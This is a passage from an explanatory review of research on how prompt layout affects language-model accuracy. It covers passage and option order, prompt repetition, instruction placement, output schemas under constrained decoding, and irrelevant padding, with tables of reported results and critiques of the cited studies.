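Ok and Lee also changed what information was available to the 21 models when they processed the options. In the first experiment, they kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage. If this order works better because the options can attend to the passage, blocking that attention should lower accuracy to about the passage-last level.

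In the second experiment they kept the passage last but used activation patching to replace the model's representations of the options with those it had formed when the passage came first. They did this in the middle and later layers and left the rest of the prompt alone. In the third experiment they repeated the options after the passage.

The table gives average accuracy for each family, calculated from their results for individual models.

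| Condition | Llama (6 models) | Gemma (4) | Qwen (11) | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 64.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 69.3 |
| Passage first, access blocked | 51.9 | 58.8 | 31.4 | 42.5 |
| Passage last | 51.5 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Passage last, options patched | 50.5 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| Passage last, options repeated | 59.2 | 67.1 | 63.1 | 62.8 |

Blocking had almost exactly the predicted effect in the Llama and Gemma models. Accuracy fell to within 3 points of the passage-last level, even though the prompt was still in the familiar order. This is the paper's best evidence that access to the passage matters and that the unfamiliar order does not fully explain the lower accuracy of passage-last prompts.

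Nine of the 11 Qwen models fell to about the level of guessing when the options' access to the passage was blocked. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 98% on SciQ with the passage first and 93% with it last, but 24.5% with access blocked. Blocking must have disrupted something else in these models, so the overall fall of 26.8 points, from 69.26% to 42.46%, exaggerates the importance of the options' access to the passage. The main text says that the three families lost similar amounts, between 25 and 28 points, but the appendix gives average losses of 12.6 points for Llama, 11.5 for Gemma and 40.1 for Qwen.

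Patching also worked in only some models. It raised accuracy by 6.0 points overall, and by more than 12 in several Qwen and Gemma models, but the Llama models did not benefit on average, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.6 points. Some of the harm may have occurred because the patched representations came from a prompt with the options in a different position.

Repeating the options helped every model and recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points. Of the three changes, only this one can be made without access to the model's internals. The result is ambiguous evidence about the cause, because the prompt now ends with the passage followed by the options. The model can use the passage when it processes the repeated options, but the passage and options are also back in the familiar order.

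### The passage can still draw on the options

Ok and Lee describe the passage as effectively inaccessible when it comes last. They back this up with a short derivation. Under causal attention, the representation $h_t$ of token $t$ depends only on the prompt up to that token:

$$h_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

If the question $Q$ and options $O$ come before the context $C$ (here, the passage), the representations of the options are $h_O = f(Q, O)$. They contain no information about the passage beyond what the question and options already give away, which in the notation of information theory is

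$$I(h_O; C \mid Q, O) = 0.$$

This is correct, but it does not establish Ok and Lee's conclusion that the model must compare the evidence with the options in the single step that produces the answer. The passage comes after the options, so its representations, $h_C = f(Q, O, C)$, can draw on them. When the model processes a sentence that supports option B, it could record that fact in its representation of the sentence for the answer step to use.

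The model therefore processes the passage without the question if the passage comes first, and the options without the passage if it comes last. Causal attention explains why the order can matter, but not which order is better. That could depend on which order was more common in training. A model that has nearly always seen the options after the passage has had little training in checking a passage against options it has already read. The evidence against familiarity as the sole cause of the accuracy gap between the two orders is good, but familiarity and causal attention may well produce it together.

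Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also tend to be more accurate when the question comes after the image. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the question first, which lets the model process the image with the question available. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 to 6.3 points in the models they tested. They suggest this may be because the models were trained with the image first.

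Models sometimes use a passage that comes after the question, though less well than one that comes before it. For most of the small models' multiple-choice answers, it made little difference whether the passage came last or was missing. But Ok and Lee also tested ten of the models on SQuAD 2.0, where the model writes its own answer. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct answer, the models averaged 61.2 with the passage before the question, 49.5 with it after the question and 17.3 with no passage. Adding four irrelevant passages widened the gap between the two orders from 11.7 to 15.1 points.

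Causal attention also fails to explain why, in the main experiment, the effect of putting the passage last depended on which option was correct. Accuracy fell by 22.4 points when the answer was A, but by only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, but all four options come before the passage, so none can attend to it. If the models tended to choose D when the passage came last, that would produce the same result.

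### Stronger models and reasoning

The main experiment used models that are small by current standards, but the gap also appears in larger ones. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, scored 66.8% on LogiQA with the passage first and 46.7% with it last. Ok and Lee also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google, with thinking mode off. The table shows its average accuracy over the four reading tests.

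| Prompt | Passage first | Passage last | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.4 | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92.9 | 90.9 | 72.9 |

The gap was 11.8 points with direct answers, not much smaller than in the open models, but only 2.0 points with step-by-step reasoning. The smaller gap fits the causal-attention explanation, since the reasoning comes after both the options and the passage.

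Reasoning also halved the gap in the 21 small models, from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but this result is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell in both orders, to 58.1% with the passage first and 50.6% with it last, and the scoring program now had to find the answer in written text. If the program had missed the same proportion of correct answers in both orders, the gap would have shrunk only to about 12 points, so reasoning probably helped narrow it. Gemini's result is more convincing because reasoning improved its accuracy in both orders.

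These results support Anthropic's advice to put long documents above the question, at least for models that answer immediately. A developer can follow OpenAI's advice to put reference material near the end and still put the question after it. The order probably matters much less for a model that reasons before answering.

### Repeating the prompt

If the problem is that the model processes early parts of the prompt without access to later ones, repeating the whole prompt should help. Suppose the shop's email prompt gives the labels first, then the email, then the policy. In a second copy, the labels come after the first copy's email and policy, so the model can process them with both available. It still processes the first copy's labels without the email or policy, but it can use the second copy when it answers.

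Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When the models answered directly, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly lowered it. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance cannot explain these results, because a method with no effect would significantly raise accuracy in only three or four of 70 comparisons and lower it about as often.

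The gains were larger when multiple-choice options came before the question, as the causal-attention account predicts. To test whether the extra length caused the gains, the researchers padded prompts with full stops to the same length, but the padding did not help.

Two tests by Leviathan and colleagues show that the usual order also has a weakness. In one, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, so the model processes the list before it reaches the question that requires it to count. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. Gains of this size are not typical, because the researchers designed these two tests to show the benefit of repetition, and the tests account for only 14 of the 70 combinations.

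The effect of repetition depends on which part of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question in three question-answering tests and found no gain or loss in accuracy. If the question already follows the passage, another copy has little new context to draw on, and the model still processes the passage before the question.

Repeating the whole prompt improved accuracy very little when models reasoned step by step. Leviathan and colleagues found five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. They expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, which has much the same effect as a second copy. *Echoes as Anchors*, by Hao, Li and colleagues, also describes this spontaneous restating in many models trained to reason.

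Accuracy can fall as a model copies more of the prompt into its reasoning. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted problems with about 64,000 tokens of context. When less than 40% of its reasoning overlapped with the prompt, it got 55% to 64% of the answers right. Above that level, accuracy fell to 11%, then to zero as the overlap increased further. The copying may not have caused the errors, since a model stuck on a hard problem may both copy more and fail more often.

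In a later study, Zhang and colleagues tested repetition with reasoning on questions about images. Repeating both the image and the question raised the average score of each of the 12 models in their main experiment, by up to 1.7 points. Repeating only the text helped less when prompts allowed reasoning than when they asked for direct answers, but repeating the image and text together helped about as much in both cases. In additional tests of newer models, including one tested in four reasoning modes, the average gains were 1.6 to 4.0 points.

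They attribute the difference to the model's written reasoning being text, which can restate the question but cannot process the image again with the question available. A second copy of the image makes this possible. Access to the question may not be the only benefit. In some models, a blank image between two copies of the question also improved reasoning, apparently because the model used the extra positions to store and process information. The full stops in the text experiment brought no such gain.

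Repetition also doubles the length of the input, and Leviathan and colleagues found that it slowed the Claude models' responses to very long prompts. It is easy to try with a short prompt and a model that answers immediately, but there is less reason to use it with a model that reasons in text before answering.

### Moving the instruction

In short prompts, the position of an instruction matters less than the position of a passage. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) moved a general instruction from before a competition mathematics question to after it. Scores changed by less than 2 percentage points, and the better position varied between models and tests. A small effect is unsurprising here, because there was no passage to search and the models reasoned at length.

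The position of the instruction matters more when the input is long. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) compared templates that put the task instruction before the reference material with templates that put it after. With longer material, the models kept to the task more reliably when the instruction came after it.

*MGAL* (2026) had models fill blanks at different points in a long document, with the instruction near the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Moving the instruction improved accuracy on blanks near its new position and lowered accuracy on distant ones. Distance must matter in addition to causal attention, because an instruction at the start did not help with distant blanks even though every later token could attend to it.

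An instruction's position within a short list may hardly matter. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and how often models followed it. Models did not generally neglect the instructions in the middle.

### Conflicting instructions

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests which instruction a model follows when two conflict. The study used 1,080 scenarios with instructions that no single answer could satisfy. For example, one message specifies field names in the style "userName" and another specifies "user_name". The study covered 14 open models from three families, most with reasoning both off and on, for a total of 26 combinations. A program checked which instruction each reply followed.

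The table shows the range of results in each family, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the two instructions.

| Instruction the model followed | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later of two in separate messages | 69–89 | 60–81 | 51–58 |
| The first of two in one message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| A policy in the system message, against a later message | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

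The first row covers conflicts among the user's request, the result of a tool and a saved note. A further test placed the instructions inside realistic text, such as a page of notes. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of the 26 combinations. But when two conflicting lines were in the same message, every model usually followed the first. A rule that models follow the last instruction would therefore fail if a developer merged two messages into one.

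In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the rate at which models followed a policy was 6 to 49 points lower when it was at the start of the system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. The chat formats put descriptions of the available tools in the system message, so moving the policy also changed its position relative to them. For rules that do not conflict, Eliav found that which message worked better depended on the model.

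These percentages measure priority, not accuracy. A question in a reading test has the same correct answer regardless of the order of the prompt's parts. But if one message asks for "userName" and a later one asks for "user_name", neither answer is clearly correct, and a sensible person might take the later message as a correction. Swapping the two messages can therefore change what the prompt asks for, not just its layout. The study cannot show that moving a lone instruction to the end makes a model more accurate or more likely to follow that instruction.

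The measured rate also depends on which replies are counted. The larger gpt-oss model followed the system policy in 76% of the replies that chose a side, but in only 51% of all usable replies, because it often took no action or asked a question. Judging by a keyword search, no more than 3% of the replies that chose a side in a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged about it in any of the 26 combinations. A developer whose template contradicts itself is therefore unlikely to learn of it from the model's answers.

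## Output schemas: where they are placed and what they cost

Developers can move the schema, like other parts of a prompt, but its position is only one of three choices they make about it. Suppose the shop's software needs each label as a JSON object. The first choice is whether to define "refund", "exchange" and "refuse" in a message or in the separate schema. The second is what to name the fields, and the third is whether to require JSON from the model or let it answer freely and convert the answer later. Only the first choice is purely about layout, because a new field name changes the wording and requiring JSON changes the instruction.

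The three choices differ greatly in how much they affect accuracy. Moving the definitions makes little difference for most models, but requiring structured output can lower accuracy by tens of percentage points if it keeps the model from reasoning before it answers.

### Moving the definitions

Lin tested the first choice with 48 short workplace messages, 12 for each of the four made-up labels. The labels describe how a message's argument is structured, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The test used six models, some with reasoning both off and on, for a total of ten configurations. Each configuration labelled all the messages five times for each placement of the definitions, always answering in JSON.

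The table shows accuracy in per cent with reasoning off. In the last column, the system message has the correct definitions, but the schema attaches them to the wrong labels.

| Model | No definitions | Schema | System message | User message | System message, wrong schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 74.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 |
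| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 93.3 |

With labels but no definitions, nine of the ten configurations scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 did better because it used only two of the labels and happened to match them to the right kinds of message.

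GPT-5.4 scored 80.00% with the definitions in the schema and 91.25% with them in the system message. GPT-4.1 had a similar gap, but the other four models' scores differed by less than 1.5 points between the two placements. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 100% with either placement.

The gap of 11.25 points amounts to only five or six of the 48 messages. Lin's standard errors of about half a point cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same messages. If the two placements gave different results on only six messages, and the system message did better on all six, chance would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. If the split were seven to one, the figure would be 7%. The gap is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

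The loss from using a schema may also have less to do with the schema than Lin suggests. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did even worse with the definitions in the user message. GPT-5.4 scored 23 points lower that way than with the definitions in the system message, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. When Lin kept the definitions in the system message but wrote them as a block of JSON, GPT-5.4 scored 78.75%, slightly less than with the schema. Since a schema is also written in JSON, the notation could explain this model's whole loss with the schema. Lin calls the effect of JSON notation minor compared with that of placement, but for GPT-5.4 it was slightly larger than the loss from moving the definitions into the schema.

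The wrong schema definitions in the last column change the content as well as the layout, but they show that models use the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 7%, far below chance, so it must have followed the schema instead of the system message. GPT-5.5, which had scored 100% with correct definitions in either place, lost 27 points. A developer who updates the definitions in the prompt but not in the schema could lose more accuracy than any choice of placement would gain.

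### Field names as instructions

Many providers can enforce a schema with constrained decoding. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If $V$ is the set of permitted tokens and $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, the constrained probability of a permitted token is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in V} p(u).$$

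When the schema requires a field called "steps" next, the software permits only the tokens of that name, so the model has to write them. The name is then part of the sequence, and the model can draw on it when writing the field's contents. A field name can therefore work as an instruction given partway through the answer.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested how the name of a schema field affects accuracy in seven open models. Each response had an answer field and a reasoning field, which Le named either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The prompt also described the schema, so Le could change the name in the prompt, in the schema that the decoder enforced, or in both. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, in per cent.

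| Model | Short name in both | Long name in decoder only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
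| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 |

Changing only the name that the decoder enforced helped five models, by 2 to 8 points, and hurt two, including Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 12. But the prompt still called the field "steps" while the decoder forced the model to write a different name, and a developer would normally use the same schema in both places. With the long name in both, six of the seven models scored 3 to 14 points higher than with the short name in both, including Llama-3.2-3B, which gained 8. Its earlier loss may therefore have come from the mismatch rather than from the long name.

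The effects were less consistent in other settings. On Math500, a harder test, changing the enforced name had a clear effect on only two models, and both lost accuracy. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's 6-point gain became a 13-point loss when Le raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8, though the effects on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed. Le tried only one long name, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its meaning from that of its length.

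### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024), an early zero-shot study, found that the best output format depended on the model. It tested ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three Llama 2 models on 11 tasks, mostly classification. ChatGPT scored 79.6% when the prompt named no format, 78.6% when it asked for a Python list, 78.5% for JSON and 73.2% for CSV. JSON was the best format for the smallest and largest Llama models, and naming no format was the worst choice for the middle one. Cohen's article for the researchers' institute, *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question*, presents naming no format as the best choice overall, but that holds only for ChatGPT.

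Salinas and Morstatter also sent ChatGPT the same JSON prompt with OpenAI's setting for valid JSON turned on. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 73.2%, whereas asking for JSON without the setting had lowered it by only 1 point.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated these two costs on a larger scale and found the opposite balance. They had models answer the same questions in three ways:

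- freely
- with a prompt that asked for a format
- with that same prompt and constrained decoding

For six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. The tests covered mathematics, science and logic, and used four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX).

The prompts that requested a format also included a grammar and worked examples, which the free version lacked, so the 3.9-point drop reflects the combined effect of all three. Averaging over other versions, including some without examples, gives similar results, with 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% for a requested format and 55.7% for an enforced one. The scoring program searched for an answer even in badly formed output, so extraction failures probably explain little of the drop. Such failures hid more than 30 points of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in the earlier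 study *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024).

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained between 1 and 3 points on average from the request. But GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when constrained decoding enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. It did not have this problem with JSON.

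Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, made the same three-way comparison with JSON on 200 GSM8K problems and found that enforcing the format could reduce accuracy far more than asking for it. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

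The 25-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B accounts for most of the difference from *The Format Tax*. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and requesting JSON raised its accuracy by 4 points on Verma's arithmetic problems but lowered it by 9 points on Lee and colleagues' harder mathematics. Neither study's average reliably predicts the effect on another model or task.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement should never hurt if everything else is equal. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and the schema permits the correct answer $Y^*$. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each token in $Y^*$ by $Z_t$, the total probability of the tokens that the schema permits at that step. Since $Z_t$ is at most 1,

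$$P_{\text{constrained}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*).$$

In tests on eleven open models, constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding with the same prompt. Part of the gain came from extra information in the stricter schemas. On a puzzle about the last letters of four names, for instance, these schemas allowed only four-letter answers.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a case that seems to contradict the proof. Qwen2.5-1.5B converted meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON. It got 91.5% right with only an instruction in the prompt to use JSON, and 48.0% when constrained decoding enforced the format, although every entry was valid in both conditions. All the errors under enforcement included a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

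The proof covers only one exact sequence of tokens, but a model can write the same calendar entry with different spacing or with the fields in a different order. If the schema forbids the version the model would have written, the model has to write another and may make a mistake in it. That could explain Ray's result. The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays the same, but it may change if the model has to reason inside the JSON.

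### Capacity and room to reason

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the losses depend on how much capacity the task leaves a model. On this account, keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields competes with reasoning, so a format reduces accuracy only slightly on easy problems but much more on problems near the model's limit. On GSM8K, JSON changed the accuracy of four commercial models by at most 4 points, and none of the changes was significant. Fan also cites *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

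Fan's main experiment used 100 competition mathematics problems and a long JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check. To separate the effect of JSON from that of longer instructions, Fan also asked for the same analysis in prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with a short request to think step by step, with the prose version and with the JSON version. On the same three prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7%, 80.7% and 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. For these two models, longer instructions therefore account for less than a third of the drop between the short request and the JSON version.

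Haiku lost accuracy mainly because of a limit on answer length. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit the limit. With 8,192 tokens, its JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, higher than its prose accuracy under the smaller limit. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it made almost no difference, so its drop in accuracy is better evidence that formatting can interfere with reasoning itself.

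Spare capacity is hard to measure separately from the losses it is supposed to explain. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without JSON. Fan points out that on problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665, but this difference mainly explains why Haiku ran out of room. Large models can also lose accuracy. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcing JSON raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut that of Hermes-4-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

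Fan also varied the schema's size. These results come from separate runs, so the scores for free reasoning differ slightly from those above.

| Form of the answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 92.3 | 86.0 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| JSON, answer only | 91.7 | 89.7 | 17.0 | 53.7 |
| JSON, one reasoning field | 95.7 | 90.3 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
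| JSON, list of steps | 93.7 | 86.0 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| JSON, full schema | 93.0 | 55.3 | 42.3 | 36.3 |

Requiring JSON with one reasoning field barely reduced accuracy, even for the weaker models. GPT-4o's accuracy collapsed when the schema had only an answer field, and recovered completely with a reasoning field. Sonnet's 93.0% with the full schema is doubtful, because two later runs gave 60% and 63%. Fan blames changes in the provider's service, but Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. If the later runs are right, the full schema can reduce a strong model's accuracy too.

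The table also helps reconcile Fan's results with those of Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues' schemas for mathematics asked only for reasoning and an answer. Fan's schema with one reasoning field was similar and also caused no loss for Haiku. The large loss in Fan's results came from a much longer schema and a tight token limit.

The two studies still differ on whether output schemas reduce the accuracy of the best commercial models. Fan suggests that these models seem unaffected only because the tests are too easy, and gave 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, to Claude Opus 4.7. The model scored 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only with free reasoning and three only with JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

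Lee and colleagues and Fan agree that models should reason before they format. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely, then convert the answer in a second call. This was significantly more accurate than asking for the format directly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and significantly less accurate in two. Letting the models think privately before giving a formatted answer helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11. Fan asked for both stages in a single response, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% with free reasoning.

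A reasoning field inside the schema can have much the same effect, provided it comes before the answer. When Lin added such a field to the schema that held the definitions, accuracy rose by 15 to 24 points in all five configurations with room to improve. GPT-5.4 rose from 80% to 100%, a larger gain than it got from moving the definitions to the system message. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a logic system whose schema starts each part of the answer with a free-text reasoning field. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one test and slightly higher on the others.

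Tasks that need little reasoning may not need the extra field. Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 points on arithmetic when Verma enforced JSON, but on simple calls to software tools it chose the right function and arguments about 55% of the time with or without an enforced schema. It already wrote valid calls without enforcement.

A format request can also make answers less varied, which matters for tasks with many acceptable answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used open requests such as naming a tree. On average, models gave less unusual answers when required to reply in a data format rather than prose, but the difference was significant for only six of the 44 models individually.

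## Irrelevant text, padding and prompt length

Leftover instructions and irrelevant documents can add hundreds or thousands of words to a prompt. The evidence that such padding lowers accuracy is strongest when the added text resembles the material of the problem, competes with the useful instructions, or runs to thousands of tokens. In a controlled test of ten models, 750 words of ordinary unrelated prose had almost no effect on accuracy.

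### Length, distraction and displacement

Suppose the shop pastes a page about its history between the returns policy and the customer's email, and accuracy falls. The cause could be the longer prompt, whatever the page contains. The page could also distract the model with something that looks relevant, such as the length of a guarantee. Or it could lower accuracy by moving the policy further from the email that the model has to compare it with.

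A length-matched control helps to separate these effects. The researcher replaces the page with the same amount of neutral filler in the same place. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without any addition, the total change splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{page}} - A_0 = (A_{\text{filler}} - A_0) + (A_{\text{page}} - A_{\text{filler}}).$$

If accuracy is 90% with nothing added, 88% with filler and 82% with the page, the content of the page accounts for 6 of the 8 points lost. The other 2 could come from the added length or from the filler separating the policy from the email. Putting the filler before both avoids that separation.

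Images make it possible to separate the effect of irrelevant content from that of prompt length fairly cleanly, because a black image takes up the same number of tokens as any other image of the same size. *Back to the Question* (2026) gave vision-language models irrelevant images, then replaced each with a black image of the same size. The content of the images accounted for 69% to 81% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model.

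Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, so studies control for length with different kinds of filler. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which studies long conversations, replaces a message with a neutral text repeated to the same length. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) replaces worked examples with random tokens and finds that length alone produced between 14% and 79% of the change that the examples caused in models' internal representations. A study without this control could easily attribute an effect of length to the examples. But a model may also react to the repetition or the random tokens, in which case the control measures more than length.

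### One irrelevant sentence

The best-known early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), added only one sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. One problem is to find Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, which is irrelevant to the answer.

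When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 44.0% to 29.0% accuracy zero-shot, and from 95.0% to 72.4% with one worked example. These drops may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. Some of those successes could have been lucky, and the model might have failed those problems after any edit.

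In the test with one worked example, accuracy was 80.7% when the added irrelevant sentence was off the topic of the problem (someone's shoe size, for instance) and 63.1% when it was on topic. Both additions are a single sentence, so length can't explain most of that gap. Sentences that mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences with unconnected names. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information recovered about 5 points with the worked example, but only 1.5 points zero-shot.

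Accuracy falls further as more irrelevant statements are added to a prompt. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between 1 and 15 such statements to arithmetic problems, in prompts with five worked examples. On problems that need five steps of reasoning, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy on the steps fell from 43% with one statement to 19% with fifteen. Each added statement also lengthens the prompt, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of length.

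Even an unrelated sentence can weaken a small model's preference for the right answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied open base models that complete phrases such as "The capital of Germany is". In their main example, putting "Computers are useful" before the phrase lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, that would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third, though it could still be the top answer. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2. These additions differ in both length and content, so the example alone doesn't show whether length or content matters.

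### Filling the context window

In the MIT study *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) added Wikipedia pages, financial documents and news articles to school arithmetic questions until the prompt filled up to 90% of the model's context window. They also tried smaller additions, including harmless background details and odd instructions, such as to name a colour before every adjective. The prompts had no worked examples.

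| Addition | Models tested | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant documents | 10 | −55.9 |
| Odd or misleading instruction | 13 | −8.5 |
| Background details | 13 | −7.0 |
| Background details and an instruction | 13 | −12.9 |

These figures are percentage points, not relative losses, although the paper calls them percentage differences in the number of correct answers. Each experiment had 56 questions, and apart from rounding errors, every model's loss is a whole number of questions divided by 56. The result for Llama-3.1-8B confirms this. The model failed to answer any of the questions when given irrelevant documents, which would be a relative loss of 100%, but the table gives its loss as 75%.

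The 56-point average is a poor estimate of how much ordinary clutter lowers accuracy. The documents came after the question, under a line describing them as possibly useful for answering it, so the prompt was misleading about their relevance. Models gave no answer about 30% of the time, often because they repeated facts from the documents in a loop until they ran out of tokens. The amount of added text also depended on the size of each model's context window, so the models did not all face the same test, and there was no length-matched control.

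The result for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, is encouraging for newer models. It lost only 3.6 points, or two questions, while GPT-4o lost 62.5. With so few questions and mostly one run of each, a change of a few points in a single model could easily be chance, but the gap between these two models is too large to be explained that way.

### Length with little or no distraction

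Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove distraction altogether in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into evidence and a question and put filler between them. They first used essays, then used blank spaces, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows the results with masked filler for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the summing task, the model has to add three numbers from a list of 50.

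| Model and test | Accuracy without filler (%) | Change with 3,750 masked tokens (points) | Change with 30,000 masked tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, summing | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −5.5 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, summing | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
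| Mistral, MMLU | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

Distraction can't explain these losses, because the model uses exactly the same text as in the short prompt. Du and colleagues attribute them to length alone, but the masked filler still counts towards each token's position, so the experiment measures the effect of moving the evidence 30,000 positions away from the question. The models may also never have seen such a gap in training. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible spaces. If masking simply removed a distraction, the loss should have been smaller with masked filler.

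A further experiment put the spaces first so that the evidence stayed next to the question. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. This is better evidence that length itself reduces accuracy, although the models could attend to the spaces and the strange input may have affected them.

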